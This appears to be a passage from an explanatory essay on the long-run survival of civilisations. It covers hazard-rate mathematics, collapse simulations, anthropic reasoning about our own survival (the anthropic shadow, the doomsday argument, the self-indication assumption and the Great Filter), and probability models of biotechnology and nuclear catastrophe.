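The same problem applies to anything that is supposed to keep a civilisation safe. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the hazard rates in successive centuries, then

P(surviving for ever) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

If no single rate is 100 per cent, this is greater than zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

The chance of surviving a century with hazard r is 1 − r, which is never greater than e⁻ʳ. The chance of surviving every century is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, and this bound shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, there must be some century after which the remaining hazards add up to less than, say, 10 per cent. The chance that any of them occurs can't exceed their total, so a civilisation that gets that far has at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

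The table compares three patterns of risk. In the first, the risk is always 1 per cent a century. In the second, it starts at 20 per cent and halves every century. In the third, it is 20 per cent divided by the number of the century, which gives 10 per cent in the second century, 6.7 per cent in the third and 5 per cent in the fourth.

| Centuries | Chance of survival: constant 1% | Chance of survival: 20%, halving | Chance of survival: 20% ÷ century number |
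|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% | 54% |
| 100 | 37% | 65% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 65% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0% | 65% | 5% |
| For ever | 0% | 65% | 0% |

In the halving case, the hazards are 20 per cent, 10 per cent, 5 per cent and so on, and they never add up to more than 40 per cent. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries, as it does in a time of perils.

The third case is less intuitive, because the risk falls to 0.2 per cent by the hundredth century and to one in five million by the millionth. The civilisation is still certain to be lost eventually, because the hazards add up without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. In that sum, 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed a half, as do the next four terms, the eight after those, and so on. If the risk were instead 20 per cent divided by the *square* of the century number, the civilisation would have a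 70 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Even a risk that falls steadily towards zero must therefore fall fast enough for a civilisation to have any chance of lasting for ever.

Eventual loss may still take a very long time. In the third case, the chance of survival halves only when the elapsed time grows about 32-fold. Such a civilisation has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 100 million years, the lifetime Sagan had in mind. A civilisation with a constant 1 per cent risk has essentially no chance of lasting that long, even though its risk is twenty times lower at the start.

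Thorstad's argument from continuing invention could therefore support two different conclusions. One is that the risk stays high and civilisations do not last long. The other is that invention always leaves some minimum risk. Such a minimum would make eventual loss certain, but if the risk stayed at one in 100,000 per century, a civilisation would last 10 million years on average. In practice, the total risk over a chosen period matters more than whether loss is eventually certain. If the risk in each century is small, a civilisation has about an even chance of surviving a period over which those risks add up to 0.7.

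### Repeated collapse

These calculations treat every catastrophe as final, but the survivors of a collapse might rebuild and face the same dangers again. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, by Celia Blanco and two colleagues, simulates ten futures in which technology advances by a fixed amount every year while society uses up a stock of resources. Society collapses if the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for a time, and starts again with part of its original resources.

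Living with the Land, a future with tight ecological limits, shows how the cycle works. Society begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for a century and restarts with a tenth of the original stock, which lasts only 24 years. The same cycle then repeats every 124 years. Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times with small random variations. These are some of the averages over 1,000 years:

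| Future | Collapses | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 6.6 | 38% |
| Restoration (rebuilding after an earlier collapse) | 7.5 | 57% |
| Ouroboros (repeated collapse and regrowth) | about 2 | 87% |
| Deus Ex Machina (aggressive technological expansion) | about 1.5 | 91% |
| Transhumanism (a post-biological society) | none in about two-thirds of runs | 99% |
| Golden Age and Out of Eden (abundant resources) | 0 | 100% |

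Seven of the ten futures collapse in every run. Big Brother is Watching, an authoritarian society short of resources, collapses about ten times.

The results depend most on how fast society uses its resources and what share of them it recovers after a collapse. Small changes in either can sometimes turn a society that is mostly dormant into one that is mostly active. The exception is Sword of Damocles, a high-technology future where the results depend most on the chance of disaster, which is 0.5 per cent a year, or about 39 per cent a century. Blanco and colleagues suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards.

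This conclusion depends heavily on what Blanco and colleagues assumed. They chose most of the values to fit written descriptions of each future, and they say that the values for collapse and recovery don't come from observation. They set resource use and the chance of disaster to zero in Golden Age and Out of Eden, so those two futures never collapse. Living with the Land has the fastest resource use of the ten futures, although it is described as a low-impact society. The share of technology that survives a collapse makes almost no difference, because technology in the model neither supplies resources nor creates danger. The model therefore can't test the argument that further invention keeps the risk high.

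Blanco and colleagues also suggest that long dormant periods could help explain the silence, but the effect in their results is small. If the Galaxy had a hundred civilisations, each active only 38 per cent of the time, about 38 would still be detectable at any moment.

Repeated collapse casts doubt on the idea of a single passage from danger to safety. A civilisation that fails may get another chance, and one that survives its first crisis may collapse in a later one. But the model can't show how long this could go on, because every collapse in it leads to a recovery. If 1 per cent of collapses instead ended in extinction, a civilisation that collapsed once a century would face a constant existential risk of 1 per cent a century, the first case in the earlier table, and would be certain to die out eventually.

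Such a civilisation could last for ever only if its collapses became rarer or easier to survive, fast enough for the chances of a final one to add up to a finite amount. The risk could fall if survivors learned from each disaster, or rise if each collapse left fewer resources for rebuilding. In Bostrom's imagined history, the survivors remember how to make the bomb, so a rebuilt civilisation would face that danger much earlier in its development than the first one did.

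## What one surviving civilisation can infer about its chances

Nobody has a second civilisation to study, so each of the four views has to include an interpretation of our own survival so far. Humanity has lasted for at least 200,000 years and has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 of them. How encouraging these facts are depends on how one reasons from a single case, and on whether anyone would be around to ask if things had gone badly.

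### The record since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The simplest way to turn this record into a probability is a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Assume that the chance of use is the same every year, and that before looking at the record we consider every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Then after n years without use:

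Chance of use in the next year = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Chance of another m years without use = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

With n at 81, the chance of use in the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. The chance of another century without use is 82/182, or 45 per cent.

Gott, whose forecast for our species Sagan disputed, used a rule that doesn't involve a yearly risk. He assumed that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is T ÷ (T + t). After 81 years without nuclear use, the chance of another century without it is 81/181, which is also 45 per cent.

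The two rules agree so closely because both assume almost no prior knowledge. If we treat time as continuous and all rates of nuclear use as equally likely, Laplace's rule becomes identical to Gott's.

Few people are as ignorant as Laplace's starting assumption supposes. It implies that someone in 1945 should have expected a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use every year. Someone who began with a similarly vague guess that averaged 1 per cent a year would now put the risk for next year at 0.55 per cent and the chance of a century without nuclear use at 64 per cent.

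The record itself rules out very little. If the risk of nuclear use had averaged 3.6 per cent a year, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of going 81 years without it, so the true average was probably lower. But 81 years without nuclear use is only about twice as likely at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year as at 1 per cent, so the record is weak evidence for one over the other. Over a century, the lower risk adds up to a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use and the higher to 63 per cent.

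Under either rule, the estimated risk falls with every quiet year. After another quiet century, Laplace's rule would put the following year's risk at 0.55 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent. The estimate falls because we have learned more, and it would fall even if the world were exactly as dangerous as before. It also falls too slowly to imply lasting safety, because the yearly estimates add up without limit, as risks do when each century's risk is the first century's risk divided by the number of the century.

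These figures concern the use of nuclear weapons, which is much more likely than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The figures also leave out the near-accidents, which are evidence about the risk even though none ended in war.

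### What to count

Gott's rule also gives a range. There is a 95 per cent chance that a random moment falls in the middle 95 per cent of a lifetime. At the beginning of that stretch, 2.5 per cent of the lifetime has passed and 97.5 per cent remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of it, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. The answer therefore depends heavily on whose past we use:

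| What has lasted | Years so far | 95% range for the years remaining | Chance of another century |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 51,000 to 78 million | 99.995% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 99.95% |
| Industrial society | 200 | 5 to 7,800 | 67% |
| Peace in the nuclear age (no use in war) | 81 | 2 to 3,200 | 45% |

These rows don't strictly contradict one another, because our species could outlive industrial society. But the second row seems to put the chance that industrial technology wipes us out this century below 0.05 per cent, while the third allows it to be as high as 33 per cent. The rule doesn't specify which row to use.

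We have to decide that by thinking about causes. If the danger comes from things people have built in the last 200 years, surviving the previous 199,800 shows only that we survived other dangers. But once we reason about causes, we no longer treat the present as a random moment, which is what the rule assumed.

### The natural extinction rate

Humanity's long survival is good evidence about dangers that have always been with us. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to set an upper limit on the total risk from all natural causes, including any that scientists haven't discovered. They assumed a constant yearly chance of extinction and asked how high it could be before our survival became too unlikely to believe. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year,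 it is about one in ten.

| Record of survival | Years | Yearly risk is almost certainly below | Yearly risk is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from a fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 amounts to about 0.1 per cent per century.

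Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then considered a possible selection effect. If a species needs a very long time to develop language, writing and science, everyone who studies the question will find a long history of survival behind them, however dangerous the world was. They tested this with four models of how a species becomes able to examine its own past.

In the simplest model, the ability arrives by a single stroke of luck that is equally likely at any time. The selection effect is then small. Even if the expected wait is billions of years, the stricter bound only weakens from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that succeed have to do so quickly. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million, the species that developed science would usually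 have a history of about 1,000 years, whereas ours is 200,000 years long.

Two other models, one where success needs several steps and one where it becomes more likely with time, give similar results unless early success is almost impossible. The bound fails completely only in the fourth model, where science always takes the same amount of time. If that time is just under 200,000 years, every scientist has a record as long as ours, and we can infer nothing about the risk from it.

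Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. In a very dangerous world, humans would have needed extraordinary luck to last 200,000 years, and anyone who thinks we had that luck should also allow that we might have been lucky enough to develop science early. They add that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

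The paper also compares the bound with evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 550,000 chance of dying out each year. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the median lifespan of human-like species is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

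By one estimate, volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years, far more often than the looser bound allows for extinction. But few of them can be deadly to a whole species. The largest of the last two million years was 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

None of this applies to new technology, because the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the whole period, and people have had nuclear weapons for only 0.04 per cent of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues contrast the bound with President Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. By that guess, if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would still have been more than four times their most cautious limit for all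 natural causes together.

The bound can sometimes help assess natural risks that modern conditions may have changed. For example, someone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made these diseases at least 14 times more dangerous than before.

### The anthropic shadow

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were responding to an argument that a record free of catastrophes can be seriously misleading. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that scientists underestimate how often the worst disasters happen because no one can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. They call this gap in the observable record the anthropic shadow.

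Their model has a catastrophe that strikes in a given period with probability P, and that humanity survives with probability Q. They take P as 50 per cent and Q as 10 per cent. Imagine a thousand planets like Earth. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times higher than the survivors' history suggests. In general, the factor is

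(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

Survivors who rely on the historical record tend to underestimate how probable a catastrophe is. The factor by which they underestimate it grows without limit as Q, the probability of surviving the catastrophe, approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that if an event would certainly kill everyone, the historical record should give us no confidence in any estimate of its probability.

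They think the shadow affects dangers that could have destroyed us or our ancestors, that are still poorly understood, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes qualify. For example, the lack of a recent crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid doesn't show that such asteroids are rare, because nobody could have lived to find the crater. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), an earlier version of the argument, adds that an asteroid much larger or smaller than the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs would not have led to us.

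Astronomers can get around the problem by counting asteroids in the sky, but some dangers need a less direct method. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom considered events that could destroy whole regions of space, such as a collapse of the vacuum itself. They estimated how often these events happen from the dates at which habitable planets form. If the events were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before many disasters had time to happen. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these events are more than a billion years apart on average.

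Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural dangers. By their formula, the effect would be small for nuclear war, even though we might not be here if the Cold War had gone differently. If one nuclear war in ten killed everybody, Q, the chance that humanity survives such a war, would be 90 per cent, and our record would understate the true risk of war by a factor of at most 1.11. The factor would be larger if we counted people instead of civilisations, since a war that humanity survived could still leave far fewer people to look back on it.

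### Whether the shadow exists

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. A clean record can still be informative even though all survivors have one, because survivors are much more common where the danger is low.

Suppose a certain kind of eruption always kills everyone, and that its chance in any period is either 1 per cent or 50 per cent. A planet's inhabitants survive ten periods 90 per cent of the time if the chance is 1 per cent, and 0.1 per cent of the time if it is 50 per cent. Someone alive after ten periods therefore has evidence favouring the 1 per cent chance by a factor of over 900. Their survival is evidence even though they could never have found a fatal eruption in the record.

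Thomas imagines a Martian who faces no danger herself and studies Earth from a distance. She could have found that life on Earth had died out, so its survival is clearly evidence for her about volcanoes. A person on Earth can know everything she knows about Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is on Earth and she knows she is on Mars, and Thomas sees no reason for this to affect anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

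He accepts the calculation behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the chance of an eruption were 50 per cent in each period, survivors would typically find eruptions in one period out of eleven. That doesn't mean someone who finds one eruption in eleven periods should suspect that the true chance is 50 per cent, because at that level of danger they would probably not have survived eleven periods. One eruption and no extinction in eleven periods is about 72 times more likely if the chance of an eruption is one in eleven than if it is one in two.

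On this view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues didn't need to correct their bound. In their correction, they assume that humans lasted long enough to do science, and use only the rest of the record as evidence about the risk. But lasting that long is itself evidence of low risk. When Thomas includes this evidence, he gets the uncorrected bound, even if science always takes a fixed time to develop.

The disagreement is about how we came to have this evidence. Thomas compares two studies of people on a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher goes looking for ten centenarians who eat this way, the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence for the diet. If the researcher picks ten young people at random and all ten reach 100, that is impressive evidence. Thomas thinks our position is much more like the second study. Someone who believes the universe is enormous may think our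 position is like the first, because some planets will have survivors however dangerous planets are, and only survivors can ask the question.

### The doomsday argument

To settle this, we need a rule for reasoning from the fact that we are one observer among many. MacAskill starts from the most familiar one, the self-sampling assumption, which treats each of us as a random member of our reference class.

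The rule works well in ordinary life. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* describes someone who repeatedly chooses at random between two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. That person spends two-thirds of their waiting time in the slow queue, so at a random moment of waiting, they are probably in the slow one.

Brandon Carter, who also devised the argument from timing, saw that the same rule has an alarming consequence for humanity's future, and the philosopher John Leslie developed the idea. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion, because humanity dies out fairly soon, or 200 trillion, because it lasts a long time. Suppose also that, based on ordinary evidence about threats such as weapons and asteroids, the chance of dying out soon is only 1 per cent.

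If you treat your place in the order of births as a random draw, the chance of drawing any particular place near the 100-billionth is one in 200 billion when humanity dies out soon and one in 200 trillion when it doesn't. Your actual place is therefore a thousand times more likely if humanity dies out soon, which raises the probability of humanity dying out soon from 1 per cent to 91 per cent.

One version of the doomsday argument uses no starting probabilities and works much like Gott's rule. *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument?* explains that there is a 95 per cent chance that we are not among the first 5 per cent of people, in which case the total number who will ever live is less than 20 times the number born so far. With 100 billion births so far, the limit is 2 trillion. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach it in about 15,000 years.

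The result depends more on who belongs in the reference class than on any fact about nuclear weapons or asteroids. The argument works if the class includes everyone who will ever live, but not if it includes only people alive today, because then our place in the order of births is no evidence of how many people will follow. Nobody has found an agreed way to choose the class.

The implications of the doomsday argument also depend on how many civilisations the universe contains. If there are a great many, an accident that happens to end ours early hardly changes how many observers live early in their civilisation's history. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* concludes that the argument should then make us more worried about dangers that threaten civilisations everywhere, but not about dangers that threaten only us. For example, we should worry more that undiscovered asteroids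 are numerous in general than that a particular asteroid is on course for Earth. A dangerous technology that every civilisation eventually discovers would also be a threat to civilisations everywhere.

### How the self-indication assumption cancels it

The best-known reply to the doomsday argument is the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. The philosopher Dennis Dieks suggested this reply in 1992, and the physicist Ken Olum defended it in 2002. If humanity will have 200 trillion members rather than 200 billion, there are a thousand times as many people you could have been, so your existence favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand. Your early place in the order of births favours the smaller total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

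| Stage of the reasoning | 200 billion people in total | 200 trillion people in total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 1% | 99% |
| Self-sampling, after counting your place in the order | 91% | 9% |
| Self-indication, before counting your place in the order | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| Self-indication, after counting your place in the order | 1% | 99% |

In Thomas's smaller example, a world has either 10 or 100 people, and Jacob is in it either way. Learning that he is Jacob favours the smaller world by a factor of ten, unless his existence had already favoured the larger one by the same factor. Thomas would rather not base ordinary reasoning about chances on either rule. He thinks we should expect a tossed coin to land heads half the time, however the toss affects the number of people in the world.

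*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) disputes the claim that favouring larger populations removes the doomsday argument. It allows for different ways observers might be spread through the universe, and puts the risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent a century. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. A universe of long-lived civilisations has as many people who were born 100-billionth in their species as a universe with the same number of short-lived ones, so being such a person shouldn't be evidence for either.

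The self-indication assumption has an awkward consequence of its own, which Bostrom illustrates with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and are about to do a simple experiment to find out which is true. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people think he should wait for the result.

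### Why it may favour a late filter

Escaping the doomsday argument in this way may not be much comfort. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) combines the self-indication assumption with Hanson's Great Filter and concludes that most of the filter is probably ahead of us.

In one possible universe, only one planet in a million produces a civilisation like ours, but every such civilisation expands through space. In another, every planet produces one, but only one in a million of them expands. Both have the same number of expanding civilisations, so the sky looks equally empty. But the second universe, where the filter comes late, has a million times as many civilisations in our position. Under the self-indication assumption, this multiplies the odds that we live there by a million. A prior chance of 1 in 10,000 that the filter is late would rise to 99 per cent.

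The cancellation that defeats the doomsday argument happens because both hypotheses have the same number of people who share our place in the order of births. It doesn't happen here, because a late-filter universe has far more people in our situation than an early-filter one, and nothing offsets them.

The self-sampling assumption also favours a late filter if the reference class includes people at every stage of civilisation. If the filter is early, nearly all observers belong to vast civilisations that have spread through space, and it would be strange to find ourselves on one planet, whereas our situation is typical if the filter is late. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's page *Katja Grace*, she found in her thesis that both assumptions imply larger future filter steps than we would otherwise expect. So does full non-indexical conditioning, a third approach in which one updates on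 the fact that somebody exists with exactly one's own memories and experiences.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that her argument ignores time, though its author had at first accepted it. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and an empty sky in a young galaxy would need no filter to explain it. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* began as an objection, but its author eventually decided that the argument works.

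*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* gives a more exotic reply. It argues that anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption should conclude that we are probably in a computer simulation, rather than that we are about to meet a late filter. A civilisation that spread through many galaxies could run enormous numbers of simulations of people like us, so the assumption supports the simulation hypothesis even more strongly than it supports a late filter. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the assumption.

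### Putting numbers on the effect

Sandberg and colleagues found a substantial chance that we are alone, but they didn't treat our existence as evidence that life is common. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) shows how much changes if we do treat it as evidence. Finnveden kept their very wide probability distribution for the rate at which life starts, but centred it on a far lower rate of about once in every 10¹⁰⁰ planets.

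He then estimated that some 17 million billion planets were close enough, and old enough, for a civilisation from one of them to have reached us by now. As none has, the fraction of planets that produce an intergalactic civilisation can hardly be more than one in 10¹⁵. The self-indication assumption raises the estimate as far as this limit allows, giving a median of 3.9 in 10¹⁷. At that rate we should expect about 0.7 civilisations to have reached us, so it is mildly lucky, but not surprising, that none has. On average, other civilisations would already hold about 95 per cent of the space our descendants could reach by the time our descendants arrived.

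The view that the improbable steps are behind us therefore depends partly on which rule one uses. Under the self-indication assumption, even someone who starts out thinking that life is extremely rare should end up almost certain that other civilisations exist beyond our Galaxy.

Finnveden splits his fraction into three factors: the chance that life starts, the chance that it becomes intelligent, and the chance that an intelligent species spreads to other galaxies. The self-indication assumption raises the first two, while the silence lowers the product of all three. Nothing offsets the effect of the silence on the third factor, so it falls, as in Grace's result. Finnveden limits the third factor to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 so that a late filter can't dominate the calculation.

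He sets the late filter aside because of a view about what we should do, not about what is true. He prefers a theory in which our existence isn't evidence that life is common, and in which we decide on behalf of everyone in the same position, since they will all choose as we do. If no civilisation can leave its star, there may be a huge number of copies of us, each with only a small future to win or lose. There are fewer copies if civilisations can spread, but each has much more at stake. For someone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe, these effects roughly balance, so they should use ordinary estimates of which future is more likely to decide where to put their effort.

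*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival* (Olson and Ord, 2021) keeps the late filter. In its model, civilisations like ours appear at random across the universe at an unknown rate. A fraction q of them expand, all at the same speed v, given as a fraction of the speed of light. As in Hanson and colleagues' model, new civilisations can appear only in space that no expanding civilisation has reached.

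The rate could lie anywhere over a great many powers of ten. If q is ten times lower, civilisations like ours can be ten times more common and still leave the same amount of empty space. The self-indication assumption therefore favours the lower value by a factor of ten. The volume a civilisation fills grows with the cube of its speed, so the same reasoning favours low speeds even more strongly. If P(q) and P(v) are our starting probabilities, we should replace them as follows, and then rescale them so that they add up to 100 per cent:

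P(q) → P(q) ÷ q

P(v) → P(v) ÷ v³

Suppose we think q is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 1 per cent. After the change, we should be 98 per cent confident that it is 1 per cent, and our overall chance of ever expanding falls from about 25 per cent to 2 per cent. If we think v is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, we should become 99.9 per cent confident that it is 0.1.

Olson and Ord show that harmless causes of a low q, such as a general preference for staying at home, can't account for the whole change. Suppose q is the chance of surviving until the technology exists multiplied by the chance of using it after that. If the two chances are independent, the same correction applies to each. Every independent danger that all civilisations face therefore becomes more likely to stop us.

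A search of the sky can undo part of this. If astronomers could be sure that no expanding civilisations are close enough to see, our estimate of v would return to its original value. Our estimate of q would stay the same whether the search found none or many. The correction to q would disappear only when humanity began to expand through space, which would be too late for the estimate to be useful as a guide.

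Olson and Ord argue that if the self-indication assumption is sound, very fast spacecraft should prove unexpectedly hard to build. As a test, they predict that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to a nearby star at a fifth of the speed of light, will run into frustrating difficulties. If fast travel turned out to be easy, that would discredit both the prediction and the extra pessimism about our survival. Difficulties would be weaker evidence than Olson and Ord suggest, since ambitious space projects often fail for lack of money or for ordinary engineering reasons.

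### What depends on the rule

The conclusions that people draw from our survival vary a good deal in how much they depend on these rules:

| Conclusion | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction is rare | Yes | Yes |
| Our survival since 1945 is evidence against a very high risk | Yes | Yes, more strongly |
| Earth's distant past may hide how common deadly events are | Yes, if the universe is large | No |
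| Humanity will probably end sooner than ordinary evidence suggests | Yes, if future people count | No, unless a late filter is possible |
| The filter is more likely to be ahead of us than ordinary evidence suggests | Yes, if later stages count | Yes, very strongly |

The most secure inference is that the rate of natural extinction is low. Even someone who thinks our own survival record is biased can rely on the fossils of other mammals, because their survival had no bearing on whether we would be here to study them.

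The choice between self-sampling and self-indication affects the anthropic shadow mainly for events that happened before there were any observers. In a large universe, the self-sampling assumption counts only the planets where observers eventually appeared, all of which escaped any catastrophe that would have prevented this. Nuclear war is different, because people lived both before and after the danger began. In a simple example, many civilisations each have equal numbers of people before their first nuclear century and, if they survive it, afterwards. If 80 per cent survive, 44 per cent of the people live afterwards. If only 20 per cent survive, 17 per cent do. Finding ourselves afterwards would therefore be evidence of lower danger under either assumption, favouring the 80 per cent case by a factor of 2.7 under self-sampling and 4 under self-indication.

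The doomsday argument and the late filter depend much more on the choice of rule, and published work on alien civilisations uses different rules. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Olson and Ord use self-indication, Hanson and colleagues implicitly use self-sampling, and Finnveden reasons about decisions. Some of the disagreement about the number of alien civilisations is therefore philosophical, and better telescopes won't resolve it.

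None of these approaches makes our survival more likely than ordinary evidence about the dangers suggests. Self-sampling lowers the probability through the doomsday argument, self-indication lowers it through the late filter, and Thomas's view leaves it unchanged. All of them also require a starting estimate. For the coming centuries, that estimate has to come from evidence about the weapons and AI systems, because humanity faced neither in its first 200,000 years.

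## How likely weapons and AI are to end a civilisation

The danger a weapon poses to a civilisation depends on how many people could use it to end that civilisation and how likely each of them is to do so. The physician John Sotos built a simple model from these two quantities in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. E people can each end civilisation, and each does so in a given year with probability P. Civilisation survives the year only if none of them acts, which has probability (1 − P)ᴱ. The chance that it survives y years is (1 − P)ᴱʸ, and this falls to one half at

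Median survival ≈ 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years

E is about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted about 180,000 people who frequently publish on genetic techniques. If each of them has a one in 100 million chance per year of ending civilisation, median survival is about 390 years. The two leaders would together be as dangerous if each had a yearly chance of about 0.09 per cent of ending civilisation.

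| Yearly chance that each of 180,000 people ends civilisation | Median survival |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,900 years |

Nobody can measure P anywhere near this precisely. If P were one in 100 million, the whole group would produce an attack about once every 560 years, so even a century without one would be weak evidence about whether the figure is right. Psychologists also cannot test a person for so small an inclination to kill everybody.

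Cooper (2013) had already argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that any species able to build rockets will almost immediately use the same computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a germ that kills everyone. He estimated a lifetime of about 8,000 years. In Sotos's model, an average lifetime of 8,000 years would mean that each of the 180,000 has about a one in 1.4 billion chance of attacking in a given year. The two results differ mainly because they rest on different guesses about human behaviour.

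Sotos thinks biotechnology could explain why we have not detected other civilisations. Half of the remaining civilisations die in each median lifespan, so after 80 median lifespans only about one in 10²⁴ is left. That would be enough to account for all of Hanson's filter.

### How far the model can be trusted

The model treats every attack as fatal to civilisation. As far as anyone knows, none of the 180,000 could do this alone today, so the model describes a future in which skill with genes is all an attacker needs. It also treats the attackers as independent and keeps E and P constant, with no improvement in defence. Changing one assumption at a time in the 390-year case gives very different answers:

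| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Only one attack in a hundred ends civilisation | Median of 39,000 years |
| People attack only in groups of ten | Median of 3,900 years |
| The number of capable people doubles every ten years | Median of about 48 years |
| Better defences cut the yearly risk by 1 per cent each year | 84 per cent chance of surviving for ever |

In the last case, the yearly risks add up to only 18 per cent over all future time. Attacks that fail to end civilisation could cause such an improvement, because a germ that killed a million people would frighten governments into spending far more on defence.

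People's decisions to attack may not be independent, which could lower or raise the risk. People who would attack only as part of a cult or an army produce fewer separate attempts. But a war or a popular ideology could raise P for thousands of people at once, making that period much more dangerous than the average suggests.

The weakest step in the argument is applying one civilisation's risk to all of them. Some civilisations may be safer than others, an objection that applies to the figure of one in 10²⁴ and to any late filter. If half of them faced a thousandth of that risk, nearly half of all civilisations would still exist after about 31,000 years, or 80 of the original median periods.

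### Nuclear war

With E at 2, the result depends entirely on P, which for nuclear weapons has to cover mistakes as well as decisions to attack. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain had lost contact with Moscow and reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped to calm him, though witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

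On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile flames.

Such stories are hard to turn into a probability. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar to confirm it. The incidents show that equipment and people sometimes failed, but not how often the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If there were ten incidents this serious, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 60 per cent.

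These incidents also show why Sotos's assumption that attackers act independently doesn't fit nuclear weapons. Each side watches the other, so when one prepares for war, the other becomes more likely to strike. During a crisis, the risk from the two leaders together can be much higher than the sum of their ordinary risks. Most of the danger in a century may come from a few weeks of crisis.

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters.

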